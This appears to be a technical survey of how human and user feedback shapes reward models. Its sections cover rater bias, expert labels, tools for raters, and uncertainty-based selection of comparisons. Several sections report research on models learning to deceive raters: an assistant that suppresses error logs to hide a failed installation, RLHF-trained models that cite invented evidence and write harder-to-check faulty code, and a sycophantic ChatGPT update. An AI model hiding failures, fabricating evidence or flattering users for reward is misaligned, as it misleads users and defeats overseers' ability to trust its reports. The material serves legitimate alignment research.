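Raters probably do well on most comparisons and badly on a particular kind. Suppose they are right 75% of the time on 70% of comparisons, but only 25% of the time on the other 30%, where the worse answer sounds more authoritative. Their average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of five raters is right 66% of the time, and a vote of 25 is right 70% of the time. Adding more raters cannot improve on this, because the majority settles on the wrong answer in the remaining 30% of comparisons.

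A developer cannot detect this from how often raters agree. Two raters with independent errors and 60% accuracy agree 52% of the time, while two raters from the biased pool agree 62.5% of the time, so choosing the pool with higher agreement would mean choosing the biased one.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, reports a similar pattern when language models judged whether a source article supported a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer 89% of the time, although no language model in the test matched the human labels more than 74% of the time. If their errors were independent, two judges with 74% accuracy would agree only about 62% of the time. Some of the errors the two models appear to share may be mistakes in the human labels, but the models probably also relied on the same misleading features.

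### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured one such bias in crowdworkers. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, and used hidden instructions to vary the tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The table leaves out refusals to answer.

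| Tone | Outputs in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers did | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. Other crowdworkers gave higher overall quality scores to more assertive text (a correlation of 0.68). A reward model trained on such judgements would probably learn to reward a confident tone.

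The researchers' figures come from only about 60 outputs per tone, so each figure has a standard error of around 5 percentage points. This makes the difference between cautious and assertive outputs more reliable than the smaller difference between assertive outputs and those with no instruction. The researchers also knew what they were testing and were not specialists in the outputs' subjects.

The experts' advantage may have been time as much as knowledge. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 for each pair of outputs. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error. Paying the same people to work more slowly might have narrowed the gap.

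Later work is consistent with this result but does not repeat the experiment. Gehrmann cites studies in which reward models gave higher scores to confident-sounding answers, and one in which reinforcement learning produced errors that people found increasingly hard to detect. Hosking and colleagues cite a programming study in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

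### Experts and general readers on the same texts

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the preferences of expert and general readers. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree and three language models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

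MFA-trained and general readers reached opposite verdicts on writing quality. The reported odds ratios imply that, when the models worked from a prompt alone, MFA-trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. The MFA-trained readers also agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for general readers. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

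If everyone in a group shares a standard and follows it with probability p, and the two options are equally popular, then kappa is (2p−1)². Under these assumptions, these kappa values give a p of about 82% for the MFA-trained readers and 64% for the general readers. A majority vote of about ten general readers would be as consistent as one MFA-trained reader, but it would follow the general readers' standard, under which the AI passages tended to win.

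MFA-trained readers strongly marked down passages that AI-detection software flagged as AI-written, partly because of clichés, while general readers were much less sensitive to these signs. It is unclear whether this difference reflects bias or taste. The experts may have noticed flaws that others would also dislike if someone pointed them out. But they had also written the human passages (nobody judged their own), so they may have favoured a style they were trained in.

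*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes an experiment with the same design, and probably the same data, so it should not count as a replication. The paper concludes that complex, subjective tasks such as judging writing need experts. That follows only if the developer wants the model to satisfy the experts' taste. A developer who builds a writing assistant for the general public could reasonably follow the general readers' preferences instead. Factual questions, such as whether two drugs interact, should not be decided by majority preference.

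The value of expert raters can also change when the model changes. After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, both MFA-trained readers (58% of the time) and general readers (70%) came to prefer the AI passages. Fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés that the experts had penalised. A developer who finds a large gap between expert and non-expert preferences on one version of a policy should therefore measure it again on the next version.

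Experts sometimes agree with non-experts. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists rated answers to mental health questions, and participants scored the language models' answers above those of licensed therapists on every quality. The therapists were still reluctant to recommend language models for anything beyond general information. Ratings of single answers may leave out what worried them, such as how a model would handle a crisis.

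### Disagreement among experts

Replacing crowdworkers with experts doesn't guarantee consistent labels. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 AI responses to invented mental health prompts, using a shared rubric with eight factors. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum acceptable value. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and highest on ADHD.

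If this disagreement were random, averaging would help. The average of k raters has reliability

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the ICC for one rater. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 10 psychiatrists per response at the upper end of the range and 42 at the lower end. But interviews suggested that the psychiatrists were following different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. With enough psychiatrists the average would become stable, but it could reward a compromise that none of them would use with a patient.

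Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither averaging scores nor adding raters can resolve such disagreement. Three people are too few to show how common each philosophy is or how widespread the disagreement is in the profession. Scoring may also have made the disagreement look worse, because some psychiatrists consistently gave lower scores than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A rater who marks every response down by the same amount still ranks any two responses the same way, so comparisons would remove that part of the disagreement, but not a dispute over whether a directive reply is better than an engaging one.

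Narrower questions can produce better agreement in the same field. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts rated emotional support on three qualities. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, though the last figure is very uncertain. Better instructions can also help experts agree. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), they raised the rate at which expert annotators agreed unanimously on correctness from 61% to 75%.

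An expert's advantage may also shrink just outside their specialty. In a small exercise in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed the cases where their scores differed most from a language model's, with the model's reasoning shown where available. They adopted the model's answer more often when the question was near their field than when it was within it. They may have been right to change their minds, since the exercise did not establish whose answer was correct. Still, a collector who recruits "a scientist" to judge every scientific answer may get less independent judgement on questions outside that scientist's specialty.

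### Specialists in HelpSteer3-Preference

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited specialists to build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them judged each pair. The team trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on different parts of the data and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks on which a model must pick the better response.

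| Part of the data | Extra requirement for raters | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | Work as a software engineer | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, STEM and Code | Mixed | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
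| Everything | Mixed | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The best scores were about 10 percentage points above those of earlier reward models, but some of those earlier models were built on smaller starting models. When the team trained the same starting model on the older HelpSteer2-Preference data, it scored 77.3% and 68.6% on the two benchmarks, about 5 points below the best new models on each.

Specialist raters may have contributed to this gain, but the experiment can't show how much because each group labelled different prompts. The reward model trained on STEM comparisons scored slightly higher on RM-Bench than the one trained on nearly four times as many general comparisons. This could be because of the raters' degrees, or because the prompts were harder and more like the benchmark. The model with the highest RM-Bench score was trained on comparisons from raters recruited for their languages,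 not their subject knowledge. Those raters came from a different vendor, and the model was less biased towards long responses.

The results on code suggest that specialists' labels help only if the benchmark measures what the specialists were asked to judge. On the coding part of JudgeBench, the reward model trained on software engineers' labels scored 54.8%, while the one trained on general data scored 59.5%. The published scores are all multiples of 1/42, so the gap is only two problems, but the engineers' labels still gave no visible advantage. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the engineers were told to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmark counts only correctness.

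Recruiting for skill also changed where the raters came from. Americans made up 57% of the general group and 25% of the code group, which had many more raters from India and Egypt. The guidelines required raters to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset provides little evidence about the fields where an expert's knowledge might matter most.

Raters in every group agreed closely, with kappas between 0.86 and 0.90, but the team had already discarded outlying answers and pairs with large disagreements. The general group agreed as closely as the STEM and code groups, so the kappas are not evidence that the specialists were more consistent.

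The policies trained with these reward models give another reason for caution, because the reward model with the higher RM-Bench score produced the weaker policy on Arena Hard, an automated benchmark. The starting policy scored 62.4. Training with the reward model built on General, STEM and Code raised the score to 87.0, while training with the multilingual reward model, which had the higher RM-Bench score, raised it only to 69.8.

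None of these studies isolates the effect of rater expertise on a trained reward model. Most compare only the labels, and HelpSteer3-Preference changes the prompts along with the raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that verified labels with clear guidelines substantially improve reward models, but it compares human curation with labelling by language models, not experts with non-experts.

A cleaner experiment would have experts and non-experts label the same comparisons under the same instructions. The researchers would train the same reward model on each set of labels, once with equal numbers of labels and once with equal spending, and then train a policy with each reward model. They would also need test questions whose answers came from neither group, because held-out expert labels would favour the reward model trained on expert data. If the gap between the expert and non-expert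 results closed as the non-expert dataset grew, the problem would have been random error. If the gap remained, it would point to a bias shared by the non-experts or a difference in values between the groups.

### What an expert label is worth

The information calculation gives a rough ceiling on what to pay experts. A label from an expert who is right 85% of the time is worth about 13 labels from non-experts who are right 60% of the time, about 3 if the non-experts are right 70% of the time, and only 1.4 if they are right 80% of the time. An expert who costs twice as much is therefore poor value on easy comparisons. These ratios assume random error, so they understate the expert's value wherever non-experts share a bias.

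The alternative to an expert rater may now be an automatic one rather than a crowdworker. Gehrmann writes that existing reward models and automatic metrics outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. If so, cheap labels on topics the reward model already handles well could make it worse.

Experts who can judge long responses are also hard to hire, as Gehrmann notes. A collector could first have experts and non-experts label a few hundred comparisons with known answers and look for topics on which non-experts are right less than half the time. Expert labels are hardest to replace on those topics, and the collector can send other comparisons to cheaper raters.

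### Users as raters

Users cost almost nothing as raters and know what they wanted from the model. Many products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from them as well as side-by-side choices. This feedback can be noisy. Lambert, for example, was shown two ChatGPT responses that were very close in content. Feedback can also depend on things other than the text, such as speed, since users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly.

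*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published in May 2025, describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

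Automated evaluations had looked good, and users in a small test seemed to like the update. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Because the company changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It is consistent with a bias that raters share, though. If most people enjoy agreement, millions of ratings will favour it more reliably than a hundred will.

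Careless users are an easier problem. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users responses from two models of different strength. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's response more often, while a careless one may choose at random. In a simplified version, suppose that the stronger model gives the better response a fraction q of the time, and that a user picks the better response with probability a and otherwise guesses between the two. The user then chooses the stronger model with probability

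$$\tfrac12+a\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

If q is 0.8 and a user chooses the stronger model 65% of the time, a is 0.5. If the two models are equally strong, q is 0.5 and we can't estimate a user's attention from their choices.

The estimate requires many choices from the same user. After 50 choices, the 65% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the true value of a could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. The method also makes users with unusual tastes look careless. A user who prefers short answers may often choose the weaker model after reading both responses closely, and giving that user's labels less weight would remove a real preference from the data. The method would not catch flattery either, because an attentive user can enjoy it as much as a careless one.

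## Helping raters judge outputs they cannot fully check

Even expert raters can judge only what they can see. A coding assistant may run forty commands and show a one-line summary, and a long answer may rely on sources that raters don't have time to read. Raters then have to guess at the quality of what they can't see, and a policy can get more reward by making that guess more favorable without improving its work.

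### What raters compare when part of the output is hidden

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe this problem formally. Let s be everything the policy did, o the part the rater sees, and G(s) the true quality of s. After seeing o, the rater believes with probability B(s | o) that s is what happened. The quality the rater expects is then

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

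The rater chooses between two outputs according to the Bradley–Terry model, with expected quality in place of true quality:

$$P(o\succ o')=\sigma\big(G_{\text{obs}}(o)-G_{\text{obs}}(o')\big)$$

A reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of this kind would learn G_obs (apart from its arbitrary zero point), so more labels would only help it measure more precisely how good outputs look. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it learns from the same choices.

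These raters consider every explanation for what they see and weigh each by its probability, which Lang and colleagues call an optimistic assumption. The formula can also describe a rater who has the whole text but only has time to read half of it.

### When hiding an error beats admitting it

In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can install CUDA normally, so that any error appears in the log, or it can add a command that suppresses error messages. If it suppresses them and the installation fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers.

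Lang and colleagues do not specify the penalty for hiding a failure or the probability a rater assigns to a hidden failure when a log shows only the drivers. If the penalty is 5 points and the probability is 20%, the rater expects such a log to be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1.

| What the assistant did | What the log shows | True quality | Quality the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed both | Both successes | 11 | 11 |
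| Installed the drivers and stopped | Drivers only | 1 | −1 |
| Failed to install CUDA and logged the error | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed to install CUDA and hid the error | Drivers only | −9 | −1 |

The rater prefers the hidden failure to the admitted one 95% of the time, whereas a rater who could see everything would prefer the admitted one 99.3% of the time.

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, trying with normal logging has a true value of 3.5 and also looks worth 3.5 to the rater. Trying with errors suppressed has a true value of only 1, but looks worth 5. Training on these ratings would teach the assistant to suppress errors. The result reverses only if the rater's suspicion exceeds 50%. In general, if the penalty for hiding is c, the rater favours hiding whenever their suspicion is below 5/(5 + c).

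Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. It occurs when a policy's work looks better to raters than the truly best policy's work would, and raters also overestimate it by more on average. In the example, raters overestimate the hidden failures by 8 points. These occur half the time, so the average overestimate is 4 points, compared with 0 for normal logging.

### When proving good work makes it worse

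The other failure, overjustification, happens when raters are too suspicious. A policy overjustifies if raters underestimate its work less than they would the best policy's, but its work is actually worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

Their example is another installation, this time of the NumPy package, where the default setting logs only errors. Success is worth 6 points, failure 0 and not trying 1, and half of the attempts succeed. The assistant can also produce a long log that proves success, but this loses 1 point because raters dislike reading it.

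The best policy is to install quietly, which has an average value of 3. But if the rater believes that only 10% of silent logs mean success, the rater would value a silent log at 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. The rater would then value quiet installation at 0.75 on average, and installation with the long log at 2.5. The assistant learns to produce the long log, although quiet installation would serve the user better. A chatbot might similarly learn to describe every step of a simple calculation to convince a doubtful rater.

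Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that the truly best policy doesn't also look best.

A developer who knew the raters' beliefs could correct for them. In four simulated cases, ordinary training never produced the best policy, while training that used the raters' exact beliefs produced it in three, once by luck. It failed in the remaining case, where a successful installation looked the same with or without suppressed errors, so nobody could infer from the choices how much the rater minded the suppression. In practice, nobody knows raters' beliefs this precisely, and these experiments used artificial raters. The theory establishes that the incentive exists, but measuring its strength requires experiments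 with people.

### Early evidence from trained models and human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model's errors harder for people to detect. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

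The models had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This was close to how the students checked programs, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

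Raters then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task.

| Task and reward | Rise in outputs that raters approved | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
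| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so the raters weren't putting in less effort.

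The trained models made different mistakes from the untrained ones. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited invented evidence that sounded more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on tests. One such program passed every test its raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a rater tried.

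When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, so the main cause was probably the flawed reward and not reinforcement learning itself. An automatic classifier that uses a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models, although it had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

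The experiment is strong evidence that this failure can arise by accident, but its numbers come from small models from 2023. The programming result also depends on only ten raters and a reward that did not come directly from raters. Lang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of behaviour consistent with deceptive inflation. Later work has tested whether better tools help people judge newer models' outputs.

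### Skywork-Reward-V2: giving raters tools

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives the most direct evidence that helping raters improves the reward model trained on their labels. Skywork AI gathered 40 million public comparisons from more than 40 sources and had people and language models check them in two stages.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million comparisons. For each comparison, a language model described the task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response needed, then wrote a guideline for judging the responses. Human annotators checked some of these comparisons under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult AI assistants, but could not leave the decision to them.

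The team trained a reward model on the AI-labelled comparisons and tested it on the human-checked ones. Where it made mistakes or was unsure, the team retrieved up to eight similar comparisons from the unchecked pool. A group of language models labelled these, using similar human-checked comparisons as examples. The team used the new labels in the next round.

The second stage used no human labour. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a recorded choice, the team kept the label. Otherwise, language models decided. The team also filtered the data with a second reward model, trained only on human-checked comparisons. About 26 million comparisons remained.

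The best standard model had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Quantity alone doesn't explain the gain, because in a trial on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the starting reward model, while about 290,000 checked ones were enough to beat the earlier record. Adding discarded comparisons with their labels reversed raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

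To find out where the improvement came from, the team compared ways of checking the new data in the first round. The reward model's average score rose by 2.3 points when people checked the data, but by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, when language models checked it alone. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points over their unaided labels, so a modest number of careful human labels can make automatic labelling more useful.

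A separate experiment varied the help that the human annotators received. The starting reward model scored 71.0.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The AI-written description and guideline as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search, code execution and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different set of comparisons under each condition. Before the experiment, reward models trained on these three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may reflect only differences between the sets, and the advantage of the guidelines is uncertain. Those differences are much too small to explain the gain from the full protocol, although practice may have contributed to it if the annotators used the protocol last.

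The protocol combines several tools, so the experiment can't show whether search, code execution or the assistants helped most. The annotators may also have simply passed on the assistants' opinions. The 0.1-point gain from AI labels alone makes this less likely, but the assistants the annotators consulted may have been better than the models that produced those labels.

This is one developer's test of its own method, on only one of eight rounds. Higher benchmark scores also don't guarantee a better policy, as the experiments on Tulu and Llama reward models showed. Even so, labels from people who saw only the two responses brought almost no measurable improvement, which is a good reason to spend money on tools before more unaided labels.

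### Critiques written by AI

An AI system can also point out possible mistakes to raters. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) gave raters model-written critiques of the answers they were judging. The raters found more flaws at every level of severity in roughly the same time, though the largest increase was in minor flaws. They also rated the answers lower.

However, lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, so they may have accepted some without much checking. The critique model had also learned from the same pool of raters, so it may have missed the same flaws they did. When raters compare two responses, a critique model that finds four trivial flaws in the better one and misses a serious flaw in the worse one could reverse their choice. Collectors who provide critiques should therefore do so for both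 responses and mark how serious each flaw is.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained LLM critics at OpenAI to find problems in model-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' reviews to human reviews 63% of the time, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

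The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which can spoil a preference label just as a missed bug can, because a rater could reject correct code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer false ones, so their main contribution was to filter the critic's claims. But raters can only filter out claims they can check. They can test in seconds whether a program crashes on an empty list, but they may have no way to check whether its design will cause trouble next year.

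Wen and colleagues argued in 2024 that most techniques for assisting raters had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that finds ordinary bugs may miss those that survive training because they look right.

### When help misleads

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI system's work raters should see. The system fact-checked each sentence by splitting it into claims, searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate, and each group of about 72 people saw different parts of the system's work.

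The main results cover 280 sentences on which the system was least confident. Its verdicts on these sentences were right only 60.5% of the time. The table shows how often raters were right.

| What raters saw | When the system's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

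Only search results with quoted evidence significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. They helped when the system was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Neither search results alone nor two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, made a clear difference.

Showing raters the system's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy by about 15 points on sentences the system judged correctly. The system was right on 60.5% of all sentences, so a fall of about 22 points on the rest would cancel the gain. Overall accuracy did not significantly improve, so raters' trust in the wrong verdicts must have offset most of the gain. Warning raters that the system could be wrong didn't prevent this.

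If a more accurate system gave correct verdicts on 90% of sentences, and those verdicts raised raters' accuracy on those sentences by the same amount, average accuracy would rise however badly the wrong ones misled raters. But the labels would then repeat many of the system's mistakes, and a reward model could learn those mistakes as if people had independently confirmed them.

The kind of help that worked also changed as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the fullest help, which included verdicts and confidence scores, made raters significantly less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice.

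These raters judged single sentences, and comparing two long responses may be harder. Still, the results agree with those of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and both support using tools that give raters something to check. They are also a reason for collectors to keep one group of raters working without help, because otherwise nobody would notice when a once-useful tool started to cause errors.

### Whether raters reward citations they have not checked

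Citations are meant to make checking easier, but a rater who doesn't open them may take their presence as evidence. In terms of Lang and colleagues' model, that rater can't tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one, so both raise the quality the rater expects.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern among members of the public who compared answers from chatbots with web search. They used more than 12,000 votes to estimate how features of an answer were associated with its chance of winning. Users favoured longer answers and answers that cited more sources. The researchers also used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Supporting and irrelevant citations had similar coefficients, 0.285 and 0.273. If the predictors are in standard deviations, an increase of one standard deviation in either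 kind corresponds to a rise in the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

Researchers who judge scientific answers seem less swayed by the number of citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed two datasets in which raters had access to the cited sources: SciArena, with 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, with 31 PhD-level annotators. They controlled for each answer's length and amount of unique content. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer on a given feature grows by one standard deviation.

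| Feature of the answer | SciArena (12,249 comparisons) | ResearchQA (169 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |

Diversity here means how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. An answer that cites four sources once each scores 2 bits, and one that cites a single source four times scores 0. Citing each of the four sources twice leaves diversity at 2 bits but doubles the number of citations, and the results suggest that these raters would like that answer slightly less.

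The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, which partly measures diversity, while Hou and colleagues measured the variety of sources separately from the total number of citations. The studies also used different raters and questions.

Members of the public seem to reward citations without checking them, since irrelevant ones counted almost as much as supporting ones. It is unclear whether the researchers do too. They marked down mismatched references, but a reader can spot a missing entry without opening any source, and Hou and colleagues don't report how often raters opened them. Both studies measured correlations, so answers with more citations may have won for other reasons. A direct test would show raters the same answer with supporting or irrelevant links and record which links they opened.

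AI judges without web access are a poor substitute for checking citations. Hou and colleagues altered the references in one of two answers and measured how far four language models' preference for that answer fell. The preference fell clearly when they replaced the publication years with wrong ones from the past or scrambled the words in the titles. When they attached the links to the wrong titles, it fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, and the change was significant for only two of the four models. A developer who wants accurate citations therefore needs a rater or a tool that opens the linked pages. Hou and colleagues suggest reading aids that show the key passage from each source, similar to the quoted evidence that helped Jain and colleagues' raters.

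### What time, smaller tasks and evidence can repair

More time helps when raters have the necessary information but haven't read it, as with a 5,000-token passage and a three-minute limit. If errors are random, the information calculation used for expert labels implies that tripling the time per comparison is roughly worthwhile if it raises accuracy from 60% to more than about 67%. However, Wen and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on time alone. One of their reward models was built from judgements of arguments by people who had no time limit, yet raters' error rate rose more after a language model was trained with it than after training with the reward model built from general preferences. Extra time also doesn't help when the log omits the error message a rater needs.

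Splitting the task helps when a response has too many parts for one person to check. Suppose a response makes ten factual claims, one of them false. A rater with time to check three at random will find the false claim at most 30% of the time. If the collector assigns each claim to a separate rater, and raters recognise a false claim 80% of the time, the chance rises to 80%. But if raters also wrongly reject 5% of true claims, they will reject at least one of the nine true claims 37% of the time. A collector who marks a response down for any rejected claim would therefore penalise long, accurate answers, so a second rater should confirm each rejection.

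Some faults appear only when the parts of a response are considered together. An argument can consist of true sentences and still draw a false conclusion, and a program can have correct functions that fail together. Someone still has to judge the whole response, ideally after seeing the results for its parts.

Better evidence is the only one of these remedies that reveals what was hidden. In the installation example, a log that always records whether each command succeeded would let the rater tell the hidden failure (−9) from the decision to stop (1), so the policy would no longer benefit from hiding the failure. The evidence should come from a source that the policy can't edit, because Wen and colleagues' models learned to quote selectively and to invent quotations. Evidence won't settle disagreements about values, and it may be useless to a rater who lacks the knowledge to interpret it.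 In that case, a specialist is the better remedy.

Gathering full evidence for every comparison is often impractical. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on complete information with many based on partial information. A collector could also use the fully informed judgements to correct raters' expectations. Lang and colleagues show that if raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, their estimates of its quality would be right on average even when they saw only part of its work. Real raters won't meet that standard, but the collector can tell them how often clean-looking logs from the current policy have turned out to hide a failure. If the rate is 60%, a rater who had assumed 20% would stop favouring the hidden failure in the installation example. The collector needs to update the figure after each round of training, because the old one will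 be too low if the policy has learned to hide errors.

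## Choosing comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 careful comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. A collector could save much of that time by asking only about pairs whose labels would give the reward model new information. This approach, called active learning, uses a model's current uncertainty to choose which examples people label next.

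### The selection loop

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. Language models write several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. An ensemble of reward models scores every response.
3. An acquisition rule uses the scores, and how far the ensemble's members disagree about them, to pick two responses to each prompt.
4. A rater marks the better of the two.
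5. The developer retrains the ensemble on all the labels so far and starts the next batch.

Developers work in batches because retraining after every label would keep raters waiting. However, the 50 highest-ranked pairs in a large pool may be nearly identical, since whatever makes one pair uncertain often affects similar pairs. Choosing one pair per prompt, as Melikidze and colleagues do, limits this repetition. Gleave and Irving instead draw 16 existing pairs at random and keep the one that ranks highest.

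### Measuring disagreement in an ensemble

Suppose an ensemble has K members, and member k gives response y the reward r_k(y). The ensemble's mean and spread are

$$m(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k(y),\qquad s(y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(y)-m(y)\big)^2}$$

The mean, m(y), is the estimated reward, and the spread, s(y), estimates epistemic uncertainty. Plausible rewards range from m(y) − c·s(y) to m(y) + c·s(y), where the developer chooses c.

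The zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary, which can distort the spread of rewards across the ensemble. If one of three otherwise identical members adds 5 to every reward, its predicted choices stay the same, but the spread rises from 0 to 2.9. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, therefore uses a training penalty that keeps each member's rewards centred on zero.

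Something must also make the members' predictions differ. Christiano and colleagues trained each member on a different random sample of the comparisons. Gleave and Irving also gave each member a different random final layer before training the whole network. Training several complete language models takes a lot of computation, so other developers keep one pretrained network fixed and train several small networks, called heads, on its output. *RewardUQ* penalises each head when its weights move far from their random starting values, which helps to keep the heads different.

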